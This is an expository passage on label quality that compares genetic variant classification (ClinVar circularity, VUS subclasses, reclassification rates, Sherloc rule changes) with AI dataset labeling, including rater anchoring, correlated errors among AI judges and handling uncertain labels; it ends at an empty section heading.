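In *AnnotateMissense*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) trained a model on 132,714 ClinVar variants, using 303 features that included the scores of earlier predictors. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, was 0.94 on variants held back from the same dataset. Without the features from programs that had learned from clinical databases, the best score was 0.73. Some of that drop could be due to circularity and some to the loss of useful information, but the experiment can't separate the two. On 298,353 variants that ClinVar added later, the full model scored 0.76. Muneeb and Ascher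 describe this result as agreement with later clinical labels rather than independent validation. That seems right, since the laboratories that supplied those labels could have consulted the same predictors.

Molotkov, Koboldt and Artomov (2023), in *SNPred outperforms other ensemble-based SNV pathogenicity predictors*, used conditional independence to argue that programs learn ClinVar's mistakes. Their own program, SNPred, matched 96.8% of newer ClinVar labels. If SNPred and ClinVar were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, they would match whenever both were right or both were wrong:

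a² + (1 − a)² = 0.968, which gives a = 0.984

ClinVar's error rate would then have to be about 1.6%. Even a perfect program would match 96.8% of the labels only if 3.2% of them were wrong. Molotkov and colleagues cite several studies that suggest a higher error rate, including experiments on *BRCA1* that matched about 96% of ClinVar's labels. They conclude that the best programs must be copying some errors. They call this a proof, but the margin is narrow, the experiments can be wrong too, and the error rates come from different sets of variants.

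Livesey and Marsh have better evidence, because they compared predictors with laboratory experiments. The experiments measured how 207,460 changes affected 36 human proteins, and the comparison left out any variant listed in ClinVar. They then ranked the predictors again on clinical labels. For predictors trained without human clinical or population data, performance on the two tests correlated at 0.98. For those trained on clinical labels, the correlation was 0.84, and most did better on the clinical test than their laboratory results would suggest. SNPred came first on the clinical labels and 13th on the experiments.

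The clinical test did not exclude variants that the programs had trained on, so it exaggerates the advantage they would have on new ones. The experiments are also an imperfect standard, because they may measure a function of the protein that has little to do with the disease. When a protein had several sets of results, Livesey and Marsh chose the set that best matched the predictors overall, which may make predictors as a group look more accurate than they are.

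### Raters who see the model's answer first

An AI model can influence its own answer key more directly if raters see its suggestions before they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on two datasets of subjective questions. Some workers saw a language model's suggested labels.

The model's suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident. People accepted so many that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. Testing the model against these labels, rather than labels from unassisted people, raised its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.56 for some categories.

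These were crowdworkers, and specialists might reject bad suggestions more readily. But the same problem applies in principle when a developer asks physicians to approve a model's draft labels, then reports how well the model matches the physicians.

### Nine AI judges, about two votes

AI judges can share errors without ever seeing one another's answers. A common way to measure the effect is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

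effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. If they always make the same errors, they count as one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

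All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

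Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagreed on. A model that sides with 45 people out of 100 isn't necessarily wrong. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

More capable judges don't seem to solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels, including one of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of those models was right on 91 to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

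| Panel | Judges | Effective judges (RewardBench) | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The panel with the fewest effective judges had the best accuracy on RewardBench. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did best, but it beat the three frontier models by only about ten of 300 pairs. The number of effective judges measures how much confidence their agreement adds. Greater independence alone doesn't justify replacing three excellent judges with five mediocre ones.

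Shared errors can also make a small difference between AI systems look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs. In one category, the result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

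### Training on a related model's labels

Developers also use AI judges' votes to train new models. If the judges share a blind spot, the new model may learn it, and related judges may then miss the resulting errors during testing. Tests on ClinVar favor variant predictors in a similar way.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained student models on data from different language models, then had judges from those model families compare the students. The judges tended to favour students trained on data from their own family. A developer who sees such an advantage could ask human experts to grade the same answers. If the experts found no such difference, the size of the advantage would be an estimate of how much the judges overrated the related students.

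Agreement between AI judges, as in the legal study mentioned earlier, is weak evidence that the labels in a training set are correct, because the judges could all be making the same mistake.

### Remedies and their costs

Raters can record a first verdict before they see a model's suggestion or a colleague's vote, as the two experts on a ClinGen panel usually do. They can then revise it after seeing the suggestion, provided the dataset keeps both answers. The obvious drawback is the extra time, although suggestions saved no time in the crowdworker experiment.

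A developer who can't do this for every item could have raters label a random tenth of the items without seeing the model's suggestions. If raters match the model on 70% of those items and 85% of the rest, the suggestions probably account for the 15-point difference. The developer would still have to check whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. Blinding also can't help when raters have learned the same mistake, which is presumably why AI judges that never see one another's votes still make errors on the same items.

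Rastogi and colleagues want clinical databases to document the evidence used for every classification, so that researchers can still test predictors fairly. Point scores would make this easy. For example, if a variant has 6 points and one came from a predictor, removing that point changes the label from "likely pathogenic" to "uncertain", so researchers should not use the label to test that predictor.

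AI developers could similarly store any suggestion a rater saw, the model version that produced it, and whether the rater could see other votes. They could then test a model and its successors only on labels that the model had not influenced. Storing this takes little effort if the labeling software does it automatically, but the software won't detect whether a rater consulted a chatbot in another window.

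The strongest check uses held-out evidence, which neither the raters nor the model relied on, such as a laboratory experiment or a patient's later diagnosis. This often leaves a much smaller test set. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of variants in the blood-vessel gene *ACVRL1*, began with 311 labels. Keeping only those with at least two ClinVar stars or a matching laboratory result left 117, of which nine were benign. A model without the circular inputs had an AUROC of 0.93 on this set, but with so few benign variants, the plausible range was 0.86 to 0.99. Even the stricter labels may not be fully independent, because a variant can get two stars when laboratories draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

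For AI labels, a small set of careful expert judgments may be the best available substitute. Developers often send experts only the items that judges disagree on, but most shared errors are among the items they agree on. Experts should also label a random sample of unanimous items without seeing the judges' verdict. If the judges were wrong on 9% of unanimous items, as in Kohli's study, a sample of 100 would typically reveal about nine mistakes. The developer could then estimate the true error rate at roughly 5 to 16%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out the 0.01% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

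## Uncertain as a label of its own

When a dataset of medical questions has no answer recorded for one of them, a developer can't tell from the blank why it is missing. The rater may have found too little evidence to answer, or good evidence on both sides. Several raters may have disagreed, or nobody may have looked at the question yet. The developer should respond differently in each case: look for more evidence, find out why the evidence conflicts, ask the raters to compare reasons, or send the question to a rater.

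Geneticists record some of these states separately.

| State | Example | How genetics records it |
|---|---|---|
| Little evidence | One patient has the variant, and nobody has studied it | VUS |
| Balanced evidence | Good evidence points both ways | VUS |
| Experts in conflict | One laboratory says "pathogenic", another "benign" | ClinVar reports conflicting classifications |
| Never reviewed | A paper mentions the variant, but nobody has classified it | ClinVar says "not provided", or has no entry |

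Reviewers assign the label "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS) after assessing the variant. It covers both thin and balanced evidence, because either can leave the probability of pathogenicity between roughly 10% and 90%. A conflict is different, since two laboratories can each be confident of their own label. ClinVar accepts "not provided" in place of a classification only from submitters who contribute something else, such as a publication or a laboratory measurement.

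The point total doesn't separate thin evidence from balanced evidence either, although the list of criteria does. A variant with no evidence scores 0, and so does one with 4 points in each direction. In the pilot of the forthcoming standards, Biesecker and colleagues included a variant with conflicting data and an expected score of 0, and 25 of 26 curators placed it in the lowest uncertain subclass. A family study might be enough to settle a variant that nobody has examined, but for the one with conflicting data, somebody would first have to work out why the evidence disagrees.

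AI datasets often blur more distinctions than this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) used a large public set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The released ratings combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody can tell which a rater meant. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, counts a finding as absent if the radiologist's report never mentions it. The radiologist may have looked for it and seen nothing, or may not have considered it.

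### How uncertain variants turned out

Some laboratories have long divided the VUS category into three. VUS-high variants fall just short of "likely pathogenic", VUS-low variants fall just short of "likely benign", and VUS-mid variants lie between. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, tracked 151,368 variants of all categories at four laboratories that divide VUS this way.

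| Starting subclass | Moved down (towards benign) | Moved up (towards pathogenic) | Down : up | Ended benign or likely benign | Ended pathogenic or likely pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-high | 302 | 217 | 1.4 : 1 | 2 | 217 |
| VUS-mid | 1,902 | 316 | 6.0 : 1 | 405 | 83 |
| VUS-low | 804 | 89 | 9.0 : 1 | 804 | 0 |

No VUS-low variant became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. VUS-high variants changed most often, at 10.2%.

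The ratio of 1.4 to 1 understates how informative VUS-high was. Of the 302 downward moves, 300 stopped at VUS-mid or VUS-low. Of the 219 VUS-high variants that left the uncertain category, 217 moved to the pathogenic side. This is partly because VUS-high is next to "likely pathogenic". On the draft points scale, a variant with 5 points needs one more to become "likely pathogenic" but must lose six to become "likely benign".

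Across all categories, 96.7% of the variants kept the same classification, largely because the laboratories never reviewed them again. Two of the four laboratories, Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, had tracked every review and had evaluated most of their variants only once. Among the variants they reviewed at least twice, 12.3% changed classification at Labcorp and 25.2% at Quest. Those variants may have been unusual, since a laboratory is more likely to reopen a case when a new patient or a new study turns up. Even so, an old "uncertain" label is weak evidence that a variant is still uncertain, because the laboratory may not have reviewed it since.

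None of the 893 recorded VUS-low moves ended on the pathogenic side, but the true share could still be as high as one in 300. Changes to the rules can also move VUS-low variants. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* applied newer criteria to 72 uncertain variants in the gene behind Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. One of the ten VUS-low variants became likely pathogenic, compared with 25 of the 32 VUS-high ones.

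The forthcoming standards will probably change which variants are labeled VUS-low. Bennett and colleagues expect many of today's VUS-low variants to become likely benign and some VUS-mid variants to become VUS-low. Since 83 of their VUS-mid variants were later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, this may happen more often to variants in the new VUS-low category than to those in the current one.

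### Reporting an uncertain result

A doctor can mistakenly treat a VUS as the cause of a patient's illness, which may lead to the wrong care, or dismiss one that later turns out to matter. Mighton and colleagues warn about both mistakes in their June 2026 ACMG statement. They also describe the problems with reporting too many VUS, even when everyone reads them correctly. Patients worry, and clinics spend time and money on follow-up that seldom finds a cause, because 75 to 95% of the VUS that change category move towards benign.

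Their general rule is to report a VUS when it bears on a patient's symptoms and otherwise usually leave it out. This rule assumes a single uncertain category, and subclasses let a laboratory be more selective. Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend printing the subclass on the report and suggest moving VUS-low variants to a separate section. Laboratories could omit VUS-low variants where a positive result is unlikely, as in most testing for inherited cancer risk. They could also report some VUS-high variants that the general rule would leave out. For example, a healthy person planning a child might want to know about one if their partner carries a pathogenic variant in the same gene.

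The statement also encourages laboratories to say what evidence would settle the question, such as a test of the patient's parents. This makes "uncertain" more useful, because the doctor knows what to do next.

Not everyone wants fewer uncertain results. In a survey of 828 people in 43 countries, patients and their representatives generally favoured reporting a VUS in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. Only 36 patients and representatives took part, recruited through advocacy groups, so their views may not be typical of most patients.

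People from less-studied ancestry groups receive more uncertain results because laboratories have less data to compare their variants with, not because those variants are inherently harder to classify. AI developers should expect something similar if they collect medical questions from places where their raters have little experience. Deleting every uncertain item would then remove a larger share of the questions from those places than from elsewhere.

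### Training on uncertain labels

A developer who keeps uncertain labels has to decide what a model should learn from them. The main options are:

- **Drop them**, so the model learns only from settled labels.
- **Force them** to "yes" or "no".
- **Use a soft target**, such as a probability of 0.5.
- **Train the model to express uncertainty**, for example by making "uncertain" an answer it can give.

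The best-known comparison is *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which released 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The software marked a finding "uncertain" when the radiologist hedged and left it blank when the report didn't mention it. The researchers trained models with five policies for handling the uncertain labels and tested them on X-rays from 200 patients, labeled by three radiologists. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

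| Policy for uncertain labels | Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | Filled lung tissue (consolidation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Force to "no" | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Force to "yes" | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Soft target from an earlier model | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Separate "uncertain" category | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No policy was best for every finding, and Irvin and colleagues suspect this is because radiologists hedge for different reasons. "Possible atelectasis" usually meant that the radiologist thought it was there, so forcing the label to "yes" worked well. Many uncertain heart labels described borderline cases, and a model trained without such cases will struggle to classify them. Reports often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", and expert review usually settled on atelectasis, so forcing both labels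 to "yes" trained the model to report consolidation where there was none.

The evidence for these differences is thin. The best policy beat the worst by a statistically significant margin for atelectasis and cardiomegaly, but not for consolidation or the two other findings tested. Picking the best and worst of five policies after seeing their scores also makes a gap look more convincing than it is. Although one model learned an "uncertain" category, the researchers ignored that output during testing and compared only its "yes" and "no" outputs, so they didn't test whether the "uncertain" output could alert a doctor to unclear cases.

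Later studies have mostly found small differences in accuracy. *A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis from chest x-ray images* (2021) used a soft target of 0.5 on the same dataset and scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than a published baseline on four findings and 0.01 lower on a fifth. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, trained one set of models with uncertain labels on arm and hand X-rays set to "yes" and another with them set to "no". They found no significant difference, but their training and validation data contained only 765 uncertain labels, about 0.5% of the total, which is too few for any policy to have had much effect.

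In the largest recent test, *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compared five treatments of uncertain labels on CT scans and got scores between 0.860 and 0.871. In a separate stress test, changing every uncertain label to "no" reduced the score from 0.856 to 0.828, and changing every one to "yes" reduced it to 0.785. So a developer probably needn't worry much about which sensible treatment to use, but forcing every uncertain label the same way can lower performance considerably.

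Accuracy on settled cases may be the wrong measure, though, because a model that has learned from uncertain labels should also be better at recognising cases it can't settle. In *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, models trained on randomly assigned answers for uncertain cases were less accurate than models trained on forced labels, but their uncertainty matched the radiologists' hedging more closely. This makes sense because random "yes" and "no" labels average out to roughly a soft target of 0.5.

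Deliberate soft targets seem to help in the same way. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) found that models trained on them were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. In *Incorporating label uncertainty during the training of convolutional neural networks improves performance*, Kucerenko, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2024) report that training with label uncertainty helped a model separate clear brain scans from inconclusive ones.

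Using 0.5 as the target for every uncertain finding is crude, since "probably pneumonia" and "cannot exclude pneumonia" mean different things. Experts have been inconsistent when asked to put numbers on such phrases. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) instead used language models to compare pairs of hedged sentences, then assigned each of 2,066 findings a probability based on the results.

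Researchers have also trained models to express uncertainty in words. In the first stage of training, the model in *UR²-MLLM* (2026) learns to list the areas of a chest X-ray that a radiologist described with words like "may" or "likely". The risk is that it learns the radiologists' habits, since some write "cannot exclude" out of caution even when they have little doubt.

Dropping uncertain labels can also cause problems when the model later has to classify uncertain cases. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* kept 40,894 VUS out of a classifier's training, then ran the classifier on them. It called 47.4% pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 21.9% benign or likely benign, a ratio of about 2 to 1. In Bennett's data, benign outnumbered pathogenic by 4 to 1 among the variants that left the uncertain category. The researchers who built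 the classifier attribute its result to the VUS coming mostly from patients tested for inherited cancer. That could explain some of the gap, and the variants that laboratories have reclassified aren't a random sample either. But a classifier trained only on clear cases may also be too likely to label uncertain variants as pathogenic or benign.

Nearly all of these experiments used medical images, so applying their results to chatbots is an extrapolation. For text, the right policy probably depends on why the label is uncertain. If nobody has reviewed an item, the developer should leave it out of training until someone does. If the evidence is thin, a good reference answer would say so and explain what would settle the question, as a good genetic report does. If the evidence is balanced, the answer should give both sides. If raters disagree about values, a soft target can preserve the split,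 but the chatbot shouldn't tell users that the facts are uncertain.

### Scoring with uncertain labels

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. Experts have settled 70 of them, and a model gets 63 of those right.

- On settled items, it scores 63/70, or 90%.
- If it got all 30 uncertain items wrong, it would score 63% overall.
- If it got all 30 right, it would score 93%.

A developer who reports only the 90% leaves out 30 items that are probably harder than the rest. Irvin and colleagues calculated bounds like these when they checked their software's labels against a panel of radiologists, counting every uncertain label as wrong for the lower bound and as right for the upper one.

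The range for one model is wide, but the range for the gap between two models can be much narrower. Suppose a second model gets 60 of the settled items right, so its overall range is 60 to 90%. The two models' ranges overlap almost completely. But if the models give the same answer on 28 of the 30 uncertain items, those 28 can't change the gap between them. The second model could gain at most two items on the first, so the first would still be ahead by one.

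Experts can also narrow the range by giving probabilities. If they assign each uncertain item a 70% chance of being "yes", and the model answers "yes" to all 30, it should get about 21 of them right. Its expected overall score is then 84%.

Forcing uncertain labels in a test set to "yes" or "no" hides all of this. In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, the test set has 144 cases of atelectasis if "uncertain" counts as "yes" and 88 if it counts as "no". For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the count falls from 45 to 20, so more than half of the 45 were labelled uncertain.

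The choice can also affect which model looks best. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, compared image models on skin photographs that students had rated and chest X-rays that experts had rated. They scored the models against yes-or-no labels and against soft labels made by averaging the ratings. Switching label types often changed which model ranked first. When the researchers resampled the annotations, soft labels also gave more consistent rankings.

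All these calculations assume that each uncertain item has a right answer that somebody might eventually find. When the evidence is balanced, "uncertain" may itself be the best answer for now, and a model that confidently answers "yes" should get no credit. But if the developer accepts "uncertain" as a correct answer, a model that always gives it will score 30 out of 100 regardless of the evidence. It would be better to report separately how often the model answers "uncertain" on settled and unsettled items. This requires keeping the unsettled items. HLE-Verified, a corrected version of a difficult AI exam, keeps them in a separate set.

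### Do raters use "uncertain" to avoid hard calls?

An "uncertain" button makes it easy for a tired or cautious rater to avoid a decision. In Bennett's final tally, which left out benign variants, 47% were variants of uncertain significance (VUS). That share alone doesn't show that anyone was avoiding a decision, because most of those variants may have had little evidence.

The pilot of the forthcoming standards is a better test, because every curator had the same evidence and the organisers had worked out the expected label. For 23 of the 30 variants, the rules led to a definite label. Summed across these variants, the results that Biesecker and colleagues published show that curators chose VUS instead in 19 of 613 classifications (3.1%), ten of them for a single variant. For the other seven variants, the expected label was VUS, and curators gave a definite label in 7 of 186 classifications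 (3.8%). Curators were no more likely to choose VUS wrongly than to give a definite label wrongly.

Those curators added up points against a fixed threshold, so they had little room to use "uncertain" to avoid a decision. A rater without one could use the label to mean almost anything.

Instructions matter a lot when software labels radiology reports. GPT-4o, which extracted labels for Kreutzer and colleagues, used "uncertain" too rarely. In their own hospital's test sets, it detected only 71 of the 125 reports that contained an uncertain finding. The model that Li and colleagues used chose "uncertain" too often. In 21 of its 35 errors on hedged sentences, it chose "uncertain" where a radiologist gave a definite answer. Switching to a stronger model raised kappa from 0.55 to 0.65, and adding six explicit rules about wording raised it to 0.84. The rules came from errors in the same set of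 reports, so the improvement on new reports may be smaller.

But removing the option hides uncertainty. A rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable has to pick one, and the dataset then contains the same label as it would for a confident rater. Guerdan and colleagues simulated raters in this position. When they could answer "maybe", one rating per item was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three forced ratings. The simulated raters chose "maybe" only when they found both answers reasonable, or occasionally by mistake, so we can't tell from the simulation how often real people would use it to avoid work.

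Developers could measure avoidance by asking anyone who chooses "uncertain" for a best guess, and by including some yes-or-no questions with known answers. A rater whose guesses on those questions are right 90% of the time could have answered and should choose "uncertain" less often, while a rater who is right about half the time is really uncertain. The form could also ask whether the rater had too little information or saw good arguments on both sides, which takes one more click and would help the developer decide what to do next.

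## How variant classifications change over time

A laboratory that calls a variant uncertain can give it a definite label years later. It can also withdraw a definite label that it no longer trusts. Either change is a reclassification and can result from new evidence, new rules, or the discovery of a mistake.

The *LDLR* variant could go through all three. The family evidence would raise it from 5 points to 6, making it "likely pathogenic". If the draft standards then removed its 2 points for absence from population databases, it would drop to 4 and become uncertain again without any new evidence. It would also lose 2 points and become uncertain if the rules stayed the same but a geneticist noticed that the known disease-causing change was at a neighbouring amino acid and should never have counted.

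A laboratory may reclassify a variant because it mixed up the amino acid the first time or because the classification rules changed. Only the mix-up means that the laboratory's original work was poor, but you can't tell the two apart from a record of only labels and dates.

New guidelines can change many labels at once. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* cites a study of inherited heart rhythm disorders in which 71.2% of the variants labeled pathogenic or likely pathogenic in 2010 had become variants of uncertain significance (VUS) by 2020, under updated guidelines.

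### Why published rates run from 3.6% to 58.8%

For hereditary cancer, *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene* gives recent estimates of 3.6 to 12.4%. The 58.8% figure is for arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart muscle disease in which geneticists were probably once too quick to blame rare variants. Some of the range comes from differences between diseases, but much of it comes from how researchers count.

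The denominator alone can triple the rate. In 2018 Mersch, Brown and colleagues, in *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing*, reported on 1.45 million people whom Myriad Genetics had tested for inherited cancer risk. The company had reclassified 2,048 of 26,670 different VUS, or 7.7%. But patients often share a variant, and when the researchers counted every VUS in every patient's report, the rate was 24.9%. (The counts they give, 46,890 of 184,327, come to 25.4%.)

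The VUS that Myriad resolved had each appeared in about 23 reports, and the others in about six. Each new patient with a variant can provide new evidence and prompt another review, so laboratories tend to resolve common variants first. The 7.7% is the share of the laboratory's distinct VUS that it resolved, while the 25% is closer to a patient's chance of having a VUS resolved.

Reclassification rates also depend on how long researchers wait before re-examining variants. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* re-examined 1,425 variants. More than 40% of those first reported in 2017 or earlier got a new classification, compared with 35% of those from 2018 and 4.64% of later ones. Evidence about the older variants had had more time to accumulate, but laboratories had also classified them under older rules and habits, so waiting time may not explain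 the whole difference.

The measured rate of change also depends on which variants are re-reviewed. In *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting*, Hahn (2024) reports that laboratories had reassessed 23.7% of the variants from patients at hereditary cancer clinics in Ontario and reclassified 7.2%, so about 30% of the reassessed variants got a new label. *It Is Not Carved in Stone* re-examined all 45 variants from a group of children with heart muscle disease, a median of 4.4 years after the first report, and found almost the same rate, 29%. But Harrison and Rehm found that submitters had changed only 0.79% of the 571,850 classifications they sent to ClinVar between January 2016 and July 2019. A rate that low can mean that the labels are sound or that few people have checked them.

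### Two large cohorts

Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, followed 1.69 million people tested by another company, Invitae, between September 2014 and September 2022. The tests covered many kinds of inherited disease, not only cancer. Of everyone tested, about 41% had at least one VUS, and 32% had a VUS as their only finding.

| | Myriad | Invitae |
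|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1.45 million | 1.69 million |
| Different VUS reclassified | 2,048 of 26,670 (7.7%) | 37,699 of 512,983 (7.3%) |
| Moved to benign or likely benign | 91% | 80% |
| Moved to pathogenic or likely pathogenic | 9% | 20% |
| Time until a benign result | median 14 months | mean 31 months |
| Time until a pathogenic result | median 22 months | mean 22 months |

Both companies resolved about one VUS in 13, most of them as harmless. Definite labels were much more stable. Myriad moved only 0.7% of its pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants and 0.2% of its benign and likely benign ones to a different clinical category.

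The two average waiting times are less useful than they look because they cover only the variants whose classification changed before each study ended, which excludes, for example, a VUS that will take 12 years to resolve.

CLN Stat's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls* quotes the bioethicist Wylie Burke's warning that tests for conditions other than cancer might produce more uncertain results and more mistaken labels than Myriad's did. The Invitae data support her warning about uncertain results. VUS were most common in patients tested for eye, immune and neurological disorders, partly because those tests cover more genes.

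VUS rates in the Invitae data also differed between ancestry groups. The company found one VUS for about every 46 genes it sequenced in Pacific Islander patients and one for about every 71 in Ashkenazi Jewish patients. White patients had a lower rate per gene than every other group except Ashkenazi Jewish and Hispanic patients. Chen and colleagues relied on clinicians to report each patient's ancestry, so some patients may be in the wrong group.

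They also compared the evidence behind VUS that were reclassified with the evidence behind those that weren't. Clinical evidence, such as family data, was 55 times as common among VUS that moved up and 18 times as common among those that moved down. Evidence from laboratory experiments was 12 and 3 times as common, respectively. The largest difference was for de novo evidence, which shows that a patient has a variant neither parent carries. It was more than 1,000 times as common among VUS that moved up.

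Even with a ratio like that, de novo evidence may resolve only a small share of variants. If geneticists used it for one in 100,000 unresolved VUS and one in 100 upgraded VUS, it would be 1,000 times as common among the upgrades but account for only 1% of them. Testing both parents can still be worthwhile for an individual patient.

### Ten years of changing rules at one laboratory

Invitae classifies variants with Sherloc, its own points system based on the 2015 guideline. Sherloc keeps pathogenic and benign points on separate scales, and a variant stays uncertain until it has at least 4 pathogenic or 3 benign points. Invitae revises the rules often, and the number of criteria grew from 134 to 300, according to *Ten Years of Experience with an Iterative, Points-based Variant Classification Framework*. The criteria are grouped, and a geneticist can use only one from each group, so that new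 criteria don't lead to counting the same evidence twice.

*The ten year evolution of Sherloc* covers 19 versions of the rules, from v4.2 to v7.1, which the laboratory used to classify 2.6 million variants from 5.5 million patients between 2016 and 2025. Of 32,241 variants first classified under v4.2, 3,834 started as VUS and later got a new label. For 2,801 of those (73%), the new label relied on criteria that didn't exist in v4.2.

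So even careful rechecking might have left most of these variants uncertain if the laboratory had kept its original rules. The earlier analysis, of about 65,000 VUS that changed between 2015 and 2023, also suggests this. Criteria that used new sources of data accounted for 71% of the changes, including 55% from machine learning and 14% from gnomAD, a large population database. Only 24% came from new data that the original criteria could already handle.

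These figures don't clearly separate the effects of new evidence from those of new rules. When a laboratory adds a criterion for a new database, it gets both. The same is true when it adds a criterion for large-scale experiments that measure thousands of variants in cells. *Scalable approaches for generating, validating and incorporating data from high-throughput functional assays* reports that when the laboratory added such results to Sherloc, 127 of 3,474 VUS moved up and 309 moved down, so 12.6% got a definite label.

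Machine learning, by contrast, often reinterprets data the laboratory already had. In The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, Yuya Kobayashi of Invitae says that machine learning applied to existing data was the largest cause of reclassification for variants of uncertain significance (VUS). New data from patients or public sources accounted for 30% of these reclassifications, and data gathered on purpose, such as family tests, for another 10%.

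The laboratory now depends heavily on AI-related criteria. When the researchers removed them from 615,341 recent classifications, 21% of the labels changed. In the earlier analysis, which removed every criterion added since the first version, 98% of the labels that changed went back to "uncertain". The new criteria have therefore given many patients a definite answer, but a systematic flaw in one of the models could affect thousands of labels.

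### Fewer reversals, or less time to find them?

A reversal moves a variant from the pathogenic side to the benign side, or vice versa. It is the worst kind of reclassification, because a patient may already have had surgery or skipped screening. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* reports 13 reversals in 2,909 (0.45%) for v4.2 and 7 in 61,587 (0.011%) for v7.1, and presents the drop as a sign of better accuracy.

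The reversal rate fell about fortyfold, from 0.45% under v4.2 to 0.011% under v7.1, which is too large a drop to be chance even with so few reversals. But v4.2 was the first version in the study and v7.1 the last, so there was more time, up to nine years, for someone to find a mistake in the v4.2 classifications. If reversals happen at a steady rate, 0.45% over nine years is 0.05% a year. If the v7.1 variants were followed for one year, their rate would be 0.011% a year, about a quarter of the v4.2 rate. If they were followed for only three months, it would be about 0.045% a year, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear.

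Those follow-up times are invented, and accuracy may well have improved, since more data and clearer rules ought to help. To test this fairly, researchers would count reversals within, say, two years of each classification, and only among variants that someone had reviewed again.

Even that test would miss some errors. If a computer model wrongly supports a classification and the laboratory uses the same model when it reviews the variant, the label will look stable. Family data or a new experiment could expose the mistake if the laboratory obtains them.

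### What the score predicts

The Sherloc researchers also subtracted each variant's benign points from its pathogenic points and compared the resulting score with later reclassifications. The score had a nearly linear relationship with the logarithm of the ratio of upgrades to downgrades (r² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). Each extra point therefore multiplied the ratio by about the same amount, much as each point multiplies the odds in Tavtigian's model.

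This is useful for predicting which way a VUS will move, but it is weaker evidence that the points measure the truth, because variants with a high score, like VUS-high variants, are already close to the upper threshold. Suppose a score moves up or down one point at random until it reaches +4 or −3. From a score of 3 it reaches +4 first six times out of seven, and from −2 only once in seven. Although the points in this example mean nothing, a straight line fits the log ratios for the scores from −2 to 3 with an r² of about 0.99.

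The score was much worse at predicting whether a variant would be reclassified at all (r² = 0.49). VUS that the laboratory resolved with family studies or RNA tests tended to have higher scores, but most reclassified variants had scores in the middle of the range. A laboratory that re-reviewed only the variants closest to a threshold would miss most of the changes.

### How a change reaches the patient

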